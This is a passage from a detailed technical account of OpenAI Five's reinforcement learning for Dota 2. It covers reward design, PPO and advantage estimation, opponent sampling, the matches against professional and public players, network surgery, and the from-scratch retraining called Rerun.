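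The team found one sign of such a gap by accident. While investigating a fault, someone set 128 of the learned parameters to zero, and the altered agent won about 55% of games against the unaltered one. Its shaped reward was roughly the same, which the team thinks is why training had not found the improvement. OpenAI's 2018 account also mentions a version that was already beating amateur teams despite a serious mistake in its reward, a bug that gave heroes a large penalty for reaching level 25.

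To see whether shaping was necessary, Berner and colleagues trained a separate agent on a smaller scale that received a reward only for winning or losing. This required a different discount factor γ, which they describe through the horizon

H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is the 0.133 seconds between steps. A reward that arrives one horizon later counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The agent with the shaped reward had a horizon of three minutes, and the researchers gave the other agent an hour, so that the result would still matter at the start of a game. (OpenAI Five itself began with a horizon of one minute and ended with fourteen.)

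The agent trained only on the final result reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. A hand-written script that can defeat beginners is rated about 105, and a 50-point lead on this scale means winning nearly every game. But the agent needed far more games than the one trained with the shaped reward to reach the same level, and it was still about 100 points below the version that beat the world champions. It played the opening poorly and coordinated its fights better towards the end, perhaps because late actions are closer to the result and easier to connect with it. OpenAI saw a similar result with its one-on-one bot, which learned about ten times more slowly from wins and losses alone and reached 70 on its own rating scale, compared with 90 for the best version.

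The experiment shows that an agent can learn competent Dota 2 without shaping, but it doesn't show whether one could reach the top level that way. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that learned only from wins and losses and beat the strongest human players at a much simpler strategy game, in which two armies expand across a grid and try to capture each other's base. In a separate comparison, agents trained with a shaped reward led those trained without one by 150 Elo points after 24 hours, but by only 90 after 48 hours. However, a self-play game of Generals.io lasts about 730 turns, compared with some 20,000 steps in Dota 2. Straka and colleagues also began training with the two bases close together, because a beginner that moves at random almost never finds a distant one.

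### Small steps: proximal policy optimisation

OpenAI Five learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. Early in the project, the team also considered other policy-gradient methods, Q-learning (which learns the value of each action) and evolutionary methods, but PPO was the first to show progress.

A policy gradient computed from a set of games is reliable only for the policy that played them. If the training procedure takes many steps on the same data, the policy can move far from anything the data cover, and its performance may collapse. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by removing the incentive for large changes. They compare the new probability of an action with the old one,

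k = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s),

and maximise the average of

min( k · A, clip(k, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where A is the advantage. The clip function replaces any k below 1 − ε with 1 − ε, and any k above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. OpenAI Five used ε = 0.2.

Suppose the old policy sends a hero to scout 10% of the time, and scouting has an advantage of +0.5. Raising the probability to 12% increases the expression from 0.5 to 0.6. Above 12% the expression stops increasing, so the gradient from this example is zero. If the advantage is −0.5 instead, the gradient becomes zero once the probability falls below 8%. The minimum matters when the policy has moved in the wrong direction. If other updates have cut the probability of a useful scouting move to 7%, then k is 0.7. The expression uses this value rather than the clipped value of 0.8, so the gradient still pushes the probability back up.

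Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without any limit, because learning on one task made the policy much worse than random. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a guide for programmers, notes that even with clipping, the new policy can still end up too far from the old one. Its implementation stops updating the policy early when that happens.

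### Estimating the advantage over 20,000 steps

PPO needs an estimate of each action's advantage. Adding up everything that happened in the rest of the game would include the effects of thousands of unrelated decisions. OpenAI Five used generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which relies on changes in the value function's forecast V. The surprise at step t is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

the reward received plus the new forecast minus the old one. The estimated advantage is a weighted sum of this surprise and later ones:

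Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0.95, a surprise 20 steps (2.7 seconds) after an action has about 36% of the weight of an immediate one. An action that wins the game ten minutes later therefore gets almost no direct credit for the victory. It gets credit if the forecast rises soon afterward, which can happen only once the value function has learned which situations tend to lead to wins. Planning over several minutes thus depends heavily on the quality of the forecast.

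Researchers later found a weakness in this estimate for games with hidden information. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice, and the first player wins if they match. When both choose at random, neither choice has an advantage. But after a single game, GAE with λ = 1 estimates the advantage of the first player's choice as +1 or −1, depending on the opponent's choice. These errors cancel out on average, but they make learning noisier, even with a perfect value function. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the sampled later actions with an average over all possible ones. In games small enough to compute exploitability, their method reduced it by more than 15% compared with carefully tuned alternatives. OpenAI Five could reduce the same kind of noise by averaging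 over very large batches, but this takes more compute.

An agent can also settle too early on the actions that currently look best and never find out whether others would work better. OpenAI Five's training therefore included a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions. In short test runs, a bonus weight of 0.01 worked best. Without the bonus the agent still learned, but more slowly, and a much larger bonus made its actions too random. The team lowered the weight to 0.001 later in training.

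*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) found the same pattern in a four-player card game. Against three copies of a hand-written program, PPO won 37.1% of games without the bonus, 43.5% with a moderate bonus and 39.7% with one twice as large. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact differences are uncertain.

### The training loop

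Four groups of machines worked on the training at the same time.

1. **Game machines** ran Dota 2 on between 80,000 and 172,800 processor cores. They ran the games at about half the normal speed, because each machine could then handle slightly more than twice as many.
2. **Inference GPUs** (graphics processors, which are well suited to neural networks) ran the policy. They received observations from the game machines, processed about 60 at a time and sent back actions.
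3. **Optimiser GPUs** collected the finished pieces of games and computed how to change the parameters.
4. **The controller**, a central store, kept the latest parameters for the inference GPUs to download.

A game could take up to two hours of real time, during which the parameters would change thousands of times. The game machines therefore sent data every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, and then continued the game, often with newer parameters. PPO still works when the policy that played differs slightly from the policy being updated, but the team's experiments later showed that a delay of even a few minutes slowed learning.

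Each optimiser GPU stored the incoming data as samples of 16 consecutive steps. For every update, it drew 120 samples at random from its store and computed a gradient. The system averaged the gradients from all the GPUs, and every GPU then made the same change to its copy of the parameters. After 32 such updates, the optimisers sent a new version to the controller. At the largest scale, one update used

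1,536 GPUs × 120 samples × 16 steps = 2,949,120 steps.

At 7.5 steps a second, that is about 109 hours of Dota 2, or 146 matches of 45 minutes each. Each step includes the decisions of five heroes.

A sample of 16 steps covers only 2.1 seconds. The LSTM's memory carries over from one sample to the next, but the gradient does not flow back past the start of a sample. Training could therefore directly teach the network to remember something only if the memory became useful within about two seconds. The forecast helps here too, because remembering a hidden enemy makes the forecast more accurate right away.

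OpenAI put the total experience at about 45,000 years of play, or 250 years for each day of training. The optimisers, the inference GPUs and the game machines each accounted for about 30% of the cost, and supporting machines made up the remaining 10%.

### Choosing opponents

The latest version of the agent played against itself in 80% of training games. In the other 20%, it played against an older version to prevent strategy collapse. The system stored a copy of the agent after every ten iterations of 32 updates each.

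Many old versions are too weak to teach the learner anything, so the system did not draw them evenly. Each stored version i has a score qᵢ, and its probability of being the opponent is

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ) / (e^(q₁) + e^(q₂) + … + e^(q_N)),

where N is the number of stored versions. This formula, called a softmax, turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A version whose score is one point higher than another's is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to play. New versions enter with the highest score in the pool. If an old version beats the learner, its score does not change. If the learner wins, the old version's score changes to

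qᵢ − 0.01 / (N · pᵢ).

The division by pᵢ makes the scores fair to versions that rarely play. Let wᵢ be the learner's chance of beating version i. In a game against a past opponent, the system chooses version i with probability pᵢ, and the learner then wins with probability wᵢ. The expected fall in the score is therefore

pᵢ · wᵢ · 0.01 / (N · pᵢ) = 0.01 · wᵢ / N.

The pᵢ cancels, so a version's score falls in proportion to how often it loses, however rarely it plays.

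For example, in a pool of 1,000 versions, version A might have a probability of 0.002 and version B 0.0005. If the learner always beats both, then over 10,000 games against past opponents, A plays about 20 times and loses 0.005 points each time, while B plays about 5 times and loses 0.02 each time, so both scores fall by about 0.1. If the learner beats A only half the time, A's score falls by only about 0.05, and A gradually becomes even more likely to appear relative to B.

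The resulting probabilities also show how fast the agent is improving. When it improves quickly, it beats all but its most recent versions, so the probabilities drop steeply with a version's age. When it improves slowly, much older versions still win some games and the distribution is flatter. Berner and colleagues saw the distribution flatten as training went on, and concluded that improvement had slowed after an initial period. A strategy cycle could also flatten it, since the agent might lose to an old version it has forgotten how to beat.

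In that case the method chooses the old version more often again, but only slowly. Scores never rise, so a neglected version becomes more likely to be chosen only as the others' scores fall. A version whose score is 5 points below the rest is about 148 times less likely to be chosen than each of the others. In a pool of 1,000 versions, closing that gap takes 500,000 games against past opponents, even if the learner loses every game to that version and beats all the others. OpenAI Five played 250 years of Dota a day, which included roughly that many games against past opponents. By April 2019, however, its run had passed 220,000 iterations, enough for about 22,000 stored versions, and the same recovery would have taken nearly three weeks.

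Berner and colleagues did not publish a comparison with an agent that played only against its current self, so the benefit of playing 20% of games against past versions is unknown. Some later results suggest it may have been small. Straka and colleagues' agent reached the top of its game without training against past opponents, although in matches it used an average of its parameters over roughly the last thousand iterations, which may have preserved some older skills. In Patwa's card game, an agent trained against its current self won 43.5% of its games against the hand-written program, and one trained against stored versions won 40.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared methods over 7,000 training runs in five games for which they could compute exploitability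 exactly. Methods based on fictitious play and similar ideas did no better than general policy-gradient methods such as PPO. All of these games are far smaller than Dota 2, and an agent is less likely to forget skills if it still meets every important situation in ordinary self-play.

### Randomised training games

OpenAI varied the training games, as it had for the one-on-one bot, to prepare the agent for situations that its past versions never created. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that when a test player kept beating that bot, the team increased the variation, and the player started to lose.

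For each game, the system drew both teams at random from the available heroes. This prepared the agent for any line-up people might choose. In a later test, training with many more heroes slowed early learning only modestly. The heroes also started with random changes to their level, gold, speed, armour and other properties.

The scripts normally bought a fixed set of items for each hero. In training, the system randomly removed some items and added others so that the agent would meet opponents with unfamiliar items, such as the early magic wand that had once beaten the one-on-one bot. It picked the additions according to how often people buy them for that hero, which Berner and colleagues describe as the only use of data from human games. The drawback was that the agent met unusual items mostly when playing weaker opponents, because a team with random items is usually weaker than one with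 a carefully planned set.

Randomisation could also help the agent learn tactics it would otherwise avoid. Roshan is a powerful creature that stays in one place and drops the Aegis when it dies. Early in training, every attack on Roshan failed, and the agent learned to keep away. By the time its heroes were strong enough to win, it no longer tried. The team set Roshan's health at random between zero and its full value in each training game. Even weak heroes then sometimes killed Roshan and received the reward, and the agent could go on to learn to fight it when it had more health.

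Another measure discouraged the heroes from moving as one group. Three paths, called lanes, connect the two bases, and creeps walk along all of them. At one stage, all five heroes preferred to stay together in a single lane and fight whoever came, which brought quick rewards but gave up the gold and experience available in the other two. The developers responded by assigning each hero to a random subset of the lanes and subtracting 0.15 points from its reward for every second it spent elsewhere, until a randomly chosen time in the game. Before any adjustments, a hero lost 9 points for a minute in the wrong lane, more than the reward for winning. Berner and colleagues later compared early training with and without lane assignments, found little difference, and concluded that the measure may not have been necessary.

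## OpenAI Five against human teams

Berner and colleagues list 24 games that OpenAI Five played against human teams between June 2018 and April 2019. It won 19, and its five losses all came in August 2018. In the table, L marks a loss, and "drafted" means that the two sides took turns choosing heroes before the game, as in normal Dota.

| Date | Opponent | Result | Minutes per game | Heroes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
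| 6 June 2018 | OpenAI staff | 2–0 | 15, 21 | Same five on both sides |
| 6 June 2018 | Audience members | 2–0 | 32, 24 | Same five on both sides |
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | 22, 25, 36 (L) | Drafted twice, then chosen by the audience |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | 17, 49 (L), 39 (L) | Drafted |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 | 52 (L) | Set in advance |
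| 23 August 2018 | Chinese star players | 0–1 | 46 (L) | Set in advance |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | 49, 48, 32 | Set in advance twice, then drafted |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | 24, 25, 28, 26 | Set in advance, drafted, then same five twice |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | 17, 32, 28 | Drafted twice, then "reverse drafted" |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | 38, 21 | Drafted |

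Some of the game lengths may be copying errors, since the original list gives exactly 31:33 for three different games and 20:51 for two.

### Early wins and the August losses

In June, both teams had to use the same five heroes. Players could not turn invisible, fight Roshan or place wards, which are items that reveal part of the map. Inverse objected that the bans removed basic parts of the game and that identical line-ups kept people from choosing heroes that complement one another. OpenAI lifted these four restrictions before the August matches and enlarged the pool to 18 heroes. Each side still had five invulnerable couriers instead of the usual single courier that the enemy could kill.

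On 5 August, OpenAI Five faced five strong players, four of whom had played professionally. One was Blitz, who had lost to the one-on-one bot a year earlier. The agent won the first two games in under 25 minutes each. For the third, the audience chose the agent's heroes and deliberately picked a bad combination. OpenAI (2018) reports that before this game the network predicted a 2.9% chance of winning. The prediction once rose to 17%, but the human team won.

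Four days later, in private, the agent beat the professional team Team Secret in 17 minutes and then lost two longer games. It may have had an unfair advantage in the games up to this point. According to the project's change log, the developers removed what they called "cheating" observations on 18 August, which suggests that the agent had been receiving information its opponents could not see.

The next opponents were stronger, and the rules were closer to normal. At The International in Vancouver, a third party chose the line-ups, and each team had one courier that the enemy could kill. The agent had trained with this courier rule for only six days. It lost to paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams in the world, and then to a group of Chinese stars who had won an average of about $1 million each in tournaments. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the agent kept a good chance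 of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. OpenAI said that the agent needed more training, bug fixes and fewer scripts, and did not blame the new courier rule. The Wire's *Dota Redux* reports that the five heroes seemed reluctant to split up. The map is so large that a team has to spread out to keep an advantage.

### Twelve wins in a row

OpenAI Five won all twelve of the listed games after The International. OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement to eight times as much training computation. OpenAI had also doubled the size of the LSTM three days after the second loss, which more than tripled the number of parameters. A larger network needs more computation for each update, so the two explanations overlap. The final version won 99.9% of its games against the August version, but those games used new rules that the August version had never trained with.

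Good drafting cannot fully explain the agent's twelve wins, because in six of the games it did not play a line-up it had drafted for itself. Three used line-ups from The International, two had the same heroes on both sides, and one was "reverse drafted", which probably means that the teams swapped line-ups after the draft. Against equally strong opponents, the agent would have had about a 1 in 4,096 chance of winning all twelve games. However, ten of the games were private, and the four opponents were a small sample of professional teams.

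OpenAI Five still played OG under the final system's two restrictions, a pool of 17 heroes and a ban on items that let a player control several units. The banned items were the Illusion Rune, Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style and Necronomicon, which would have required extra engineering to support. The pool had shrunk from 18 heroes because a new version of Dota changed the hero Lich too much.

### Constant pressure

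Early versions of OpenAI Five preferred large group fights to collecting gold for later. If the agents gained an early lead, they often won in under 20 minutes. If the other team avoided fighting, the agents fell behind and had no way to recover. The August results roughly fit this description, with wins after 17 to 25 minutes and losses after 36 to 52.

The rules encouraged this style. The five invulnerable couriers kept delivering healing items, so wounded heroes could continue attacking when they would normally have to retreat. Berner and colleagues think the shaped reward probably influenced the style as well.

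Later versions gave more of the gold to their strongest heroes, as human teams do, and collected resources instead of fighting when they were behind. Its two wins of about 48 minutes over Team Lithium show that the agent could by then win long games too. It still moved heroes between areas of the map much more often than people do, and it sometimes attacked with a badly wounded hero when a person would have retreated. It also readily used items and powerful spells that take a long time to recharge, while people tend to save them for a better opportunity.

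Dotabuff's *What can we learn from OpenAI* (2019), an analysis of the OG match on a Dota statistics site, explains how the movement worked. Two heroes often share a lane. When one leaves to help attack an enemy elsewhere, the other stays and collects the experience from nearby creeps, so the team loses little. A successful attack then gains more than the team lost through the journey. From about level nine, the agent's heroes also paid gold to return immediately after dying, even when no fight was urgent. Gold was spread more evenly across the team than is normal among professionals. This is compatible with the shift towards the strongest heroes, because Berner and colleagues were comparing the agent with its own earlier versions, not with professionals.

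### Choosing heroes by looking ahead

The separate program that drafted for OpenAI Five relied on the network's forecast of the result, which at the start of a game depended mainly on the two line-ups. The developers computed this forecast in advance for every possible pair of teams. There are 6,188 ways to choose five heroes from 17, and 792 ways to choose the opponents from the remaining 12, which gives

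6,188 × 792 = 4,900,896 pairs.

The drafting program then used minimax, a method that assumes the opponent will always make the reply that hurts most. It works backwards from the completed line-ups. If d is an unfinished draft and h is an available hero, the value of the draft is

V(d) = the largest V(d + h) when it is the agent's turn,

V(d) = the smallest V(d + h) when it is the opponent's turn.

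Suppose the agent is choosing between two heroes and the opponent has the last pick. If the agent picks the first hero, the opponent's possible replies leave it with a 60% or 45% chance of winning. If it picks the second, they leave it with 55% or 50%. The agent picks the second hero because its worst case is 50% rather than 45%.

The forecasts partly agreed with human opinion. They favoured the hero Sniper and gave a small advantage to the team on the Radiant side of the map, as players also do. They rated Earthshaker much lower than people do because the agent had trouble with the geometry of one of his spells.

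The method relies on the small hero pool, as Irpan (2019) pointed out. All 117 heroes would give about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ pairs of teams, more than four billion times as many, which is too many for a program to look up in a precomputed table.

### The match against OG

OG had won The International in 2018. By April 2019 it had fallen to about 11th in a ranking based on tournament results, though Irpan did not think this diminished the achievement much.

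At the start of the draft for the first game, the drafting program gave OpenAI Five a 52.8% chance of winning. OG's first hero pick raised this to 65.1%. Under minimax, the forecast can rise only when the opponent doesn't pick the best available hero, so the program rated that pick as a large mistake. It also rated OG's second and third picks as mistakes and the last two as optimal.

The network learned to forecast from games that OpenAI Five played against itself, so these percentages estimate how a line-up would do if OpenAI Five played both teams, not the chance of beating OG. One of OG's last two choices was Riki, a hero that people play very differently than OpenAI Five does.

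The network updated its forecast throughout the game. In training, the target for the last 34-second segment of a game was the result, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Earlier segments didn't contain the result, so the target for each was the network's own forecast at the end of that segment. Information about the result therefore spread gradually from late situations to earlier ones.

About five minutes into the first game, OG killed three of the agent's heroes in quick succession, and the agent's forecast chance of winning fell sharply. At about 18 minutes, the agent killed three of OG's heroes, gathered its team in the middle lane and forecast a 95% chance of winning. It won 20 minutes later. One correct forecast does not show that the agent wins 95% of such games. However, Berner and colleagues found that as training progressed, versions of Rerun, the agent OpenAI later trained from scratch,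 came to make very similar forecasts for the same game.

Other outputs predicted whether each hero would soon help destroy a particular building. In several cases, all five predictions rose before a joint attack. When two heroes attacked a tower and OG's players chased them away, the predictions for those two fell back to zero. The network's memory therefore held information about what its heroes were likely to do next, though this alone does not show that it compared several plans.

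OpenAI Five won the second game in 21 minutes.

### Four days against the public

OpenAI let anyone play OpenAI Five online from 18 to 21 April 2019 to find out whether people could reliably exploit it. In this event, called the Arena, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%, and lost 42 games to 29 teams.

People abandoned 3,140 of the games that count as wins, sometimes right after the draft. Without these games, the rate is

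(7,215 − 3,140) / (7,257 − 3,140) = 4,075 / 4,117 ≈ 99.0%.

This probably understates the agent's strength a little, since players often left because they were losing. The 99.4% may overstate it slightly, because some left for technical or personal reasons.

The first human win came after 459 games, when Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, beat OpenAI Five in a 45-minute game, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2*. The 115 people who beat the agent had an average matchmaking rating of 6,500, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, and most held the game's highest rank. The one-on-one bot of 2017, by contrast, had lost to many non-professionals within a day.

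One team won ten games in a row, which was almost a quarter of all the human victories. Its players avoided group fights and attacked buildings in separate lanes. They also killed the agent's creeps on the way to the human base. Buildings in Dota are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the agent could not easily finish an attack. The players used invisibility to escape or to attack a building and leave. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and once the agent's ancient was exposed, they destroyed it before its heroes came back to defend it.

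This strategy countered the agent's preference for fighting as a group, and it may rarely have come up in self-play. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that the agent did not learn during the Arena. A successful team could therefore repeat its plan against the same opponent.

The team's ten wins are better evidence of whether OpenAI Five could be exploited than the overall win rate is. A team with a 1% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row once in 10²⁰ attempts, and even a team with a 50% chance would do so about once in a thousand. These players had evidently found a reliable way to win. The other 28 teams that beat OpenAI Five won 32 games between them, so most won only once.

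Greg Brockman of OpenAI told GamesBeat that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that hand-written bots suffer from. Those who beat the agent had high ratings, which supports his claim. In a post quoted by ONE Esports, he acknowledged that more training would not fix weaknesses in the scripted parts, though he thought the agent could still learn to deal with invisibility. OpenAI retired the agent from competition afterward, so outsiders had only four days to look for other weaknesses.

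The Arena also let people join OpenAI Five as teammates. The agent had trained only with copies of itself, and its developers were surprised at how well it worked with people. Testers said they felt supported by the other heroes, but OpenAI did not measure whether mixed teams cooperated better than human ones.

### Was it superhuman?

Berner and colleagues call the agent's performance superhuman. Critics questioned whether the matches were fair, partly because of the agent's speed. In June 2018, it reacted in about 80 milliseconds. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) quotes Brockman's calculation of an average of 2.5 frames at 33 milliseconds each. OpenAI slowed the agent to about 200 milliseconds for the August matches, saw no change in how it played, and took this as a sign that teamwork mattered more than reflexes.

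The final agent reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, one frame faster than the figure of about 250 milliseconds that Berner and colleagues give for people. The human figure comes from an experiment on first-year medical students, because reliable data on Dota professionals were hard to find. Professionals may react faster than students in a simple test, but in a real game they also have to notice an unexpected event among many others and decide what to do. These demands don't slow the agent, whose reaction time is the same in every situation.

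Direct access to game data, which spared the agent the camera movements and clicks that people need, may have mattered more. OpenAI chose this design to avoid the computation needed to produce images and to study strategy rather than vision. Those are good reasons, but they do not show that the advantage was small. Dotabuff attributed the agent's win over OG mostly to correct split-second decisions, such as having its heroes attack the same target together and judging exactly how long a hero would survive. A match against an agent with a restricted view or a longer delay could have shown how much this precision contributed, but Berner and colleagues report no such match.

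The hero limit is the strongest reason to qualify the word "superhuman". The 17 available heroes can form only 0.004% of the five-hero teams possible in the full game. The limit may also have favoured the agent's style of constant group attacks. Several readers of Dotabuff's analysis argued that these attacks would be less effective against some of the missing heroes, which can kill whole groups of creeps quickly and defend towers almost alone.

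OpenAI expected the same method to work with more heroes, and a small experiment gave some evidence for this. An agent trained with 80 heroes learned only about 20% more slowly than one trained with 17, though the experiment covered only early training and the test games used just five heroes. Before the OG match, OpenAI tried to expand OpenAI Five's pool to as many as 25 heroes. After several weeks of training, the agent played the new heroes only at about the 95th percentile of players, and it was improving too slowly to reach professional level in time. OpenAI suggested that the network might be too small, that the new heroes might need better-matched opponents, or that they might need more training. It never tested these explanations in a match against professionals.

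In games limited to 17 heroes, OpenAI Five was stronger than almost every team that played it, including the world champions, but a well-prepared team could still beat it repeatedly.

### What players learned from it

OpenAI reported in 2018 that professionals had trained with its one-on-one bot. For the five-hero agent, the evidence is mostly suggestions about what players could learn from it. Dotabuff recommended that players try moving between lanes more often, sharing gold more evenly and returning sooner after a death, but was not sure people could copy these habits successfully. They might work only for a team that coordinates as precisely as OpenAI Five did.

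Even if professionals later played more like the agent, it would be hard to tell whether they had learned this from it. Dotabuff notes that a team called CDEC used similar movement between lanes in 2015 and finished second at The International. To show that the agent influenced professional play, someone would need to compare how often teams used these tactics before and after April 2019, and allow for the changes in each new version of Dota.

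## Training OpenAI Five a second time, and what the long run showed about learning

During OpenAI Five's ten months of training, OpenAI enlarged the network, added items and actions, and kept up with Valve's updates to Dota 2, the last of them eight days before the match against OG. Starting again after every change would have taken too long, so the team converted the existing network each time and continued training it, which Berner and colleagues call surgery. After the match, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the game. Rerun needed about a fifth of the computation and became much stronger than the first agent.

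### Enlarging a network without changing its play

A converted network should play exactly as the old one did. If π is the old policy and π̂ the new one, then for every observation o,

π̂(o) = π(o).

Suppose one layer of the network turns its inputs x into intermediate values y, and the next layer turns y into z:

y = W₁x + B₁

z = W₂y + B₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and B₁ and B₂ are constants. To make room for more intermediate values, the team extended W₁ and B₁ with random numbers R, and W₂ with zeros:

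Ŵ₁ = [W₁ ; R], B̂₁ = [B₁ ; R], Ŵ₂ = [W₂ , 0].

In the smallest possible case, x, y and z are single numbers. Let x = 3, W₁ = 2, B₁ = 1, W₂ = 0.5 and B₂ = 0. Then y = 7 and z = 3.5. A new unit with a random incoming weight of −0.4 and a random constant of 0.1 has the value −1.1. Its outgoing weight is zero, so

z = 0.5 · 7 + 0 · (−1.1) = 3.5,

as before. Training can still put the new unit to use. The gradient for the outgoing weight is proportional to the unit's value, −1.1, so the weight can move away from zero at the first update. If the incoming numbers were zero as well, the unit's value would be zero, every gradient would vanish, and the unit would never learn anything. Random outgoing weights would have the opposite problem. They would send noise through the rest of the network, and the large gradients that followed would destroy what the agent had learned.

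The team added new information in the same way. It connected three countdowns, which showed when creatures and bonuses would appear on the map, with zero weights, so they had no effect on the agent at first. Removing information was harder because the old network relied on it, so the team kept some obsolete inputs and set them to constant values.

The LSTM, the part of the network that carries its memory, did not fit this scheme. Its outputs return as inputs at the next step, so one table of weights holds both the incoming and the outgoing connections of its units. According to Berner and colleagues, random new weights would have disturbed the old units, while zeros would have given the new units identical gradients, so they would have stayed identical to one another. Zeroing only the connections from new units to old ones would seem to avoid both problems, but Berner and colleagues do not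 discuss this option. When they doubled the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units, they used small random weights, at the largest scale that did not noticeably lower the agent's rating, so the new network only approximately matched the old one.

The team had to introduce new actions more gradually. They once gave the network control of buyback, which lets a player pay to return immediately after dying, in all training games at once. The network used buyback worse than the script had, and the agent then began adapting its whole strategy to games in which teammates and opponents misused it. Its skill dropped. The team learned to introduce a new action in a few games first and slowly raise the share from 0% to 100%. If the agent's rating fell, they went back and tried again more slowly.

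After each conversion, the team set the learning rate, which controls the size of the optimiser's steps, to zero for several hours. The optimiser scales each parameter's steps using running averages of its past gradients, and these averages need time to adjust to a new network. The team also had to convert every stored past opponent, since a faulty conversion would have left the whole opponent pool permanently weaker.

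Berner and colleagues count more than twenty successful surgeries in ten months, along with many failed attempts. Their published list has only 15 dates after the start of training, but several entries combine more than one change.

### Rerun

Rerun began on 18 May 2019 with the final game, network and code. It followed a simple schedule based on what the team had learned from the first run. Each change in the table took a day or two.

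| Day | TrueSkill rating | Change that began |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 210 | Team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8 |
| 20 | 232 | Reward horizon from 3 to 6 minutes |
| 33 | 245 | Entropy bonus from 0.01 to 0.001 |
| 42 | 258 | Learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.000005 |

Berner and colleagues give Rerun's end date as 12 June in one place and 12 July in another. The July date must be correct, because they also say that Rerun took two months, and the schedule includes a change on day 42.

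OpenAI measured computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Rerun used about 150 petaflop/s-days (1.3 × 10²² operations). OpenAI Five had used about 770 (6.7 × 10²² operations) by the match against OG, and 820 by the time OpenAI switched it off nine days later. These figures cover only the machines that updated the parameters, which made up about 30% of the cost. They also leave out test runs and everything OpenAI did before OpenAI Five's training run began on 30 June 2018.

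Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. By day 42 it had also passed a rating of 254, which the version that beat the world champions had against a pool of 83 reference agents. The rating is only a partial check on whether Rerun's wins against a single opponent came from a strategy cycle, because most of the pool came from OpenAI Five's own history. Berner and colleagues report no games between Rerun and people, and they stopped the run while it was still improving.

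The team estimates that restarting after each of twenty surgeries, at two months a time, would have taken 40 months instead of 10, though in practice the team would have made fewer changes. Surgery also let the developers test features that matter only to a skilled player, which a new agent could not have used for weeks. But they see little need for surgery when the game and the code are ready from the start, and Rerun supports that view. Rerun needed relatively few resources partly because the team had already found the right settings during the first run.

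### Why the first agent levelled off lower

Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five plateaued at a lower level than Rerun, but they do not identify the cause. The two runs differed in many ways. OpenAI Five spent its first two months with the smaller LSTM and learned under rules that later changed. The team also experimented with the training settings during the run, most frantically in the days before The International in 2018, when they kept changing the learning rate in the hope of a sudden improvement. By the end, OpenAI Five's learning rate was 0.000001, a fifth of the lowest rate used in Rerun, which would have made any late improvement slow.

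The 128 parameters that worked better at zero are a small example of what such a history can leave behind. For a short time, the team chose one of four team-spirit values at random for each game and told the network which one was in force through a learned list of 128 numbers. When they dropped the idea, they could not easily remove the list, so they fixed it at one of its four entries. The numbers then only added a constant to the next layer, which already had adjustable constants of its own, so they should have been harmless. Yet they hurt the agent's performance, and random changes to them in directions other than towards zero hurt it more.

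Another possible cause is loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn after long training. A network can lose plasticity without forgetting its old skills. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) ran a comparison that resembles the one between OpenAI Five and Rerun. They trained a network to recognise five classes of images, then added five more at a time until there were 100. At each stage, they also trained a new network from scratch on the same classes. The continually trained network was better at first, but its relative performance declined after 40 classes, and by 100 its accuracy was 5% lower than the new network's.

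Dohare and colleagues found a more severe case with PPO, the method that trained OpenAI Five. A simulated ant's walking improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode, although the task had not changed. Most of the network's units had become almost permanently inactive. The ant did much better when the researchers reset a tiny fraction of little-used units at each step and added a slight penalty on large weights.

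Most changes to OpenAI Five's game added to it, and earlier training can both help and harm an agent when that happens. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained PPO agents on a series of small mazes. Agents that kept their parameters did worse than agents that started afresh when new mazes replaced the old ones. When new mazes were added to the old ones, earlier training gave the agents some benefit, but they did worse than fresh agents in unseen mazes.

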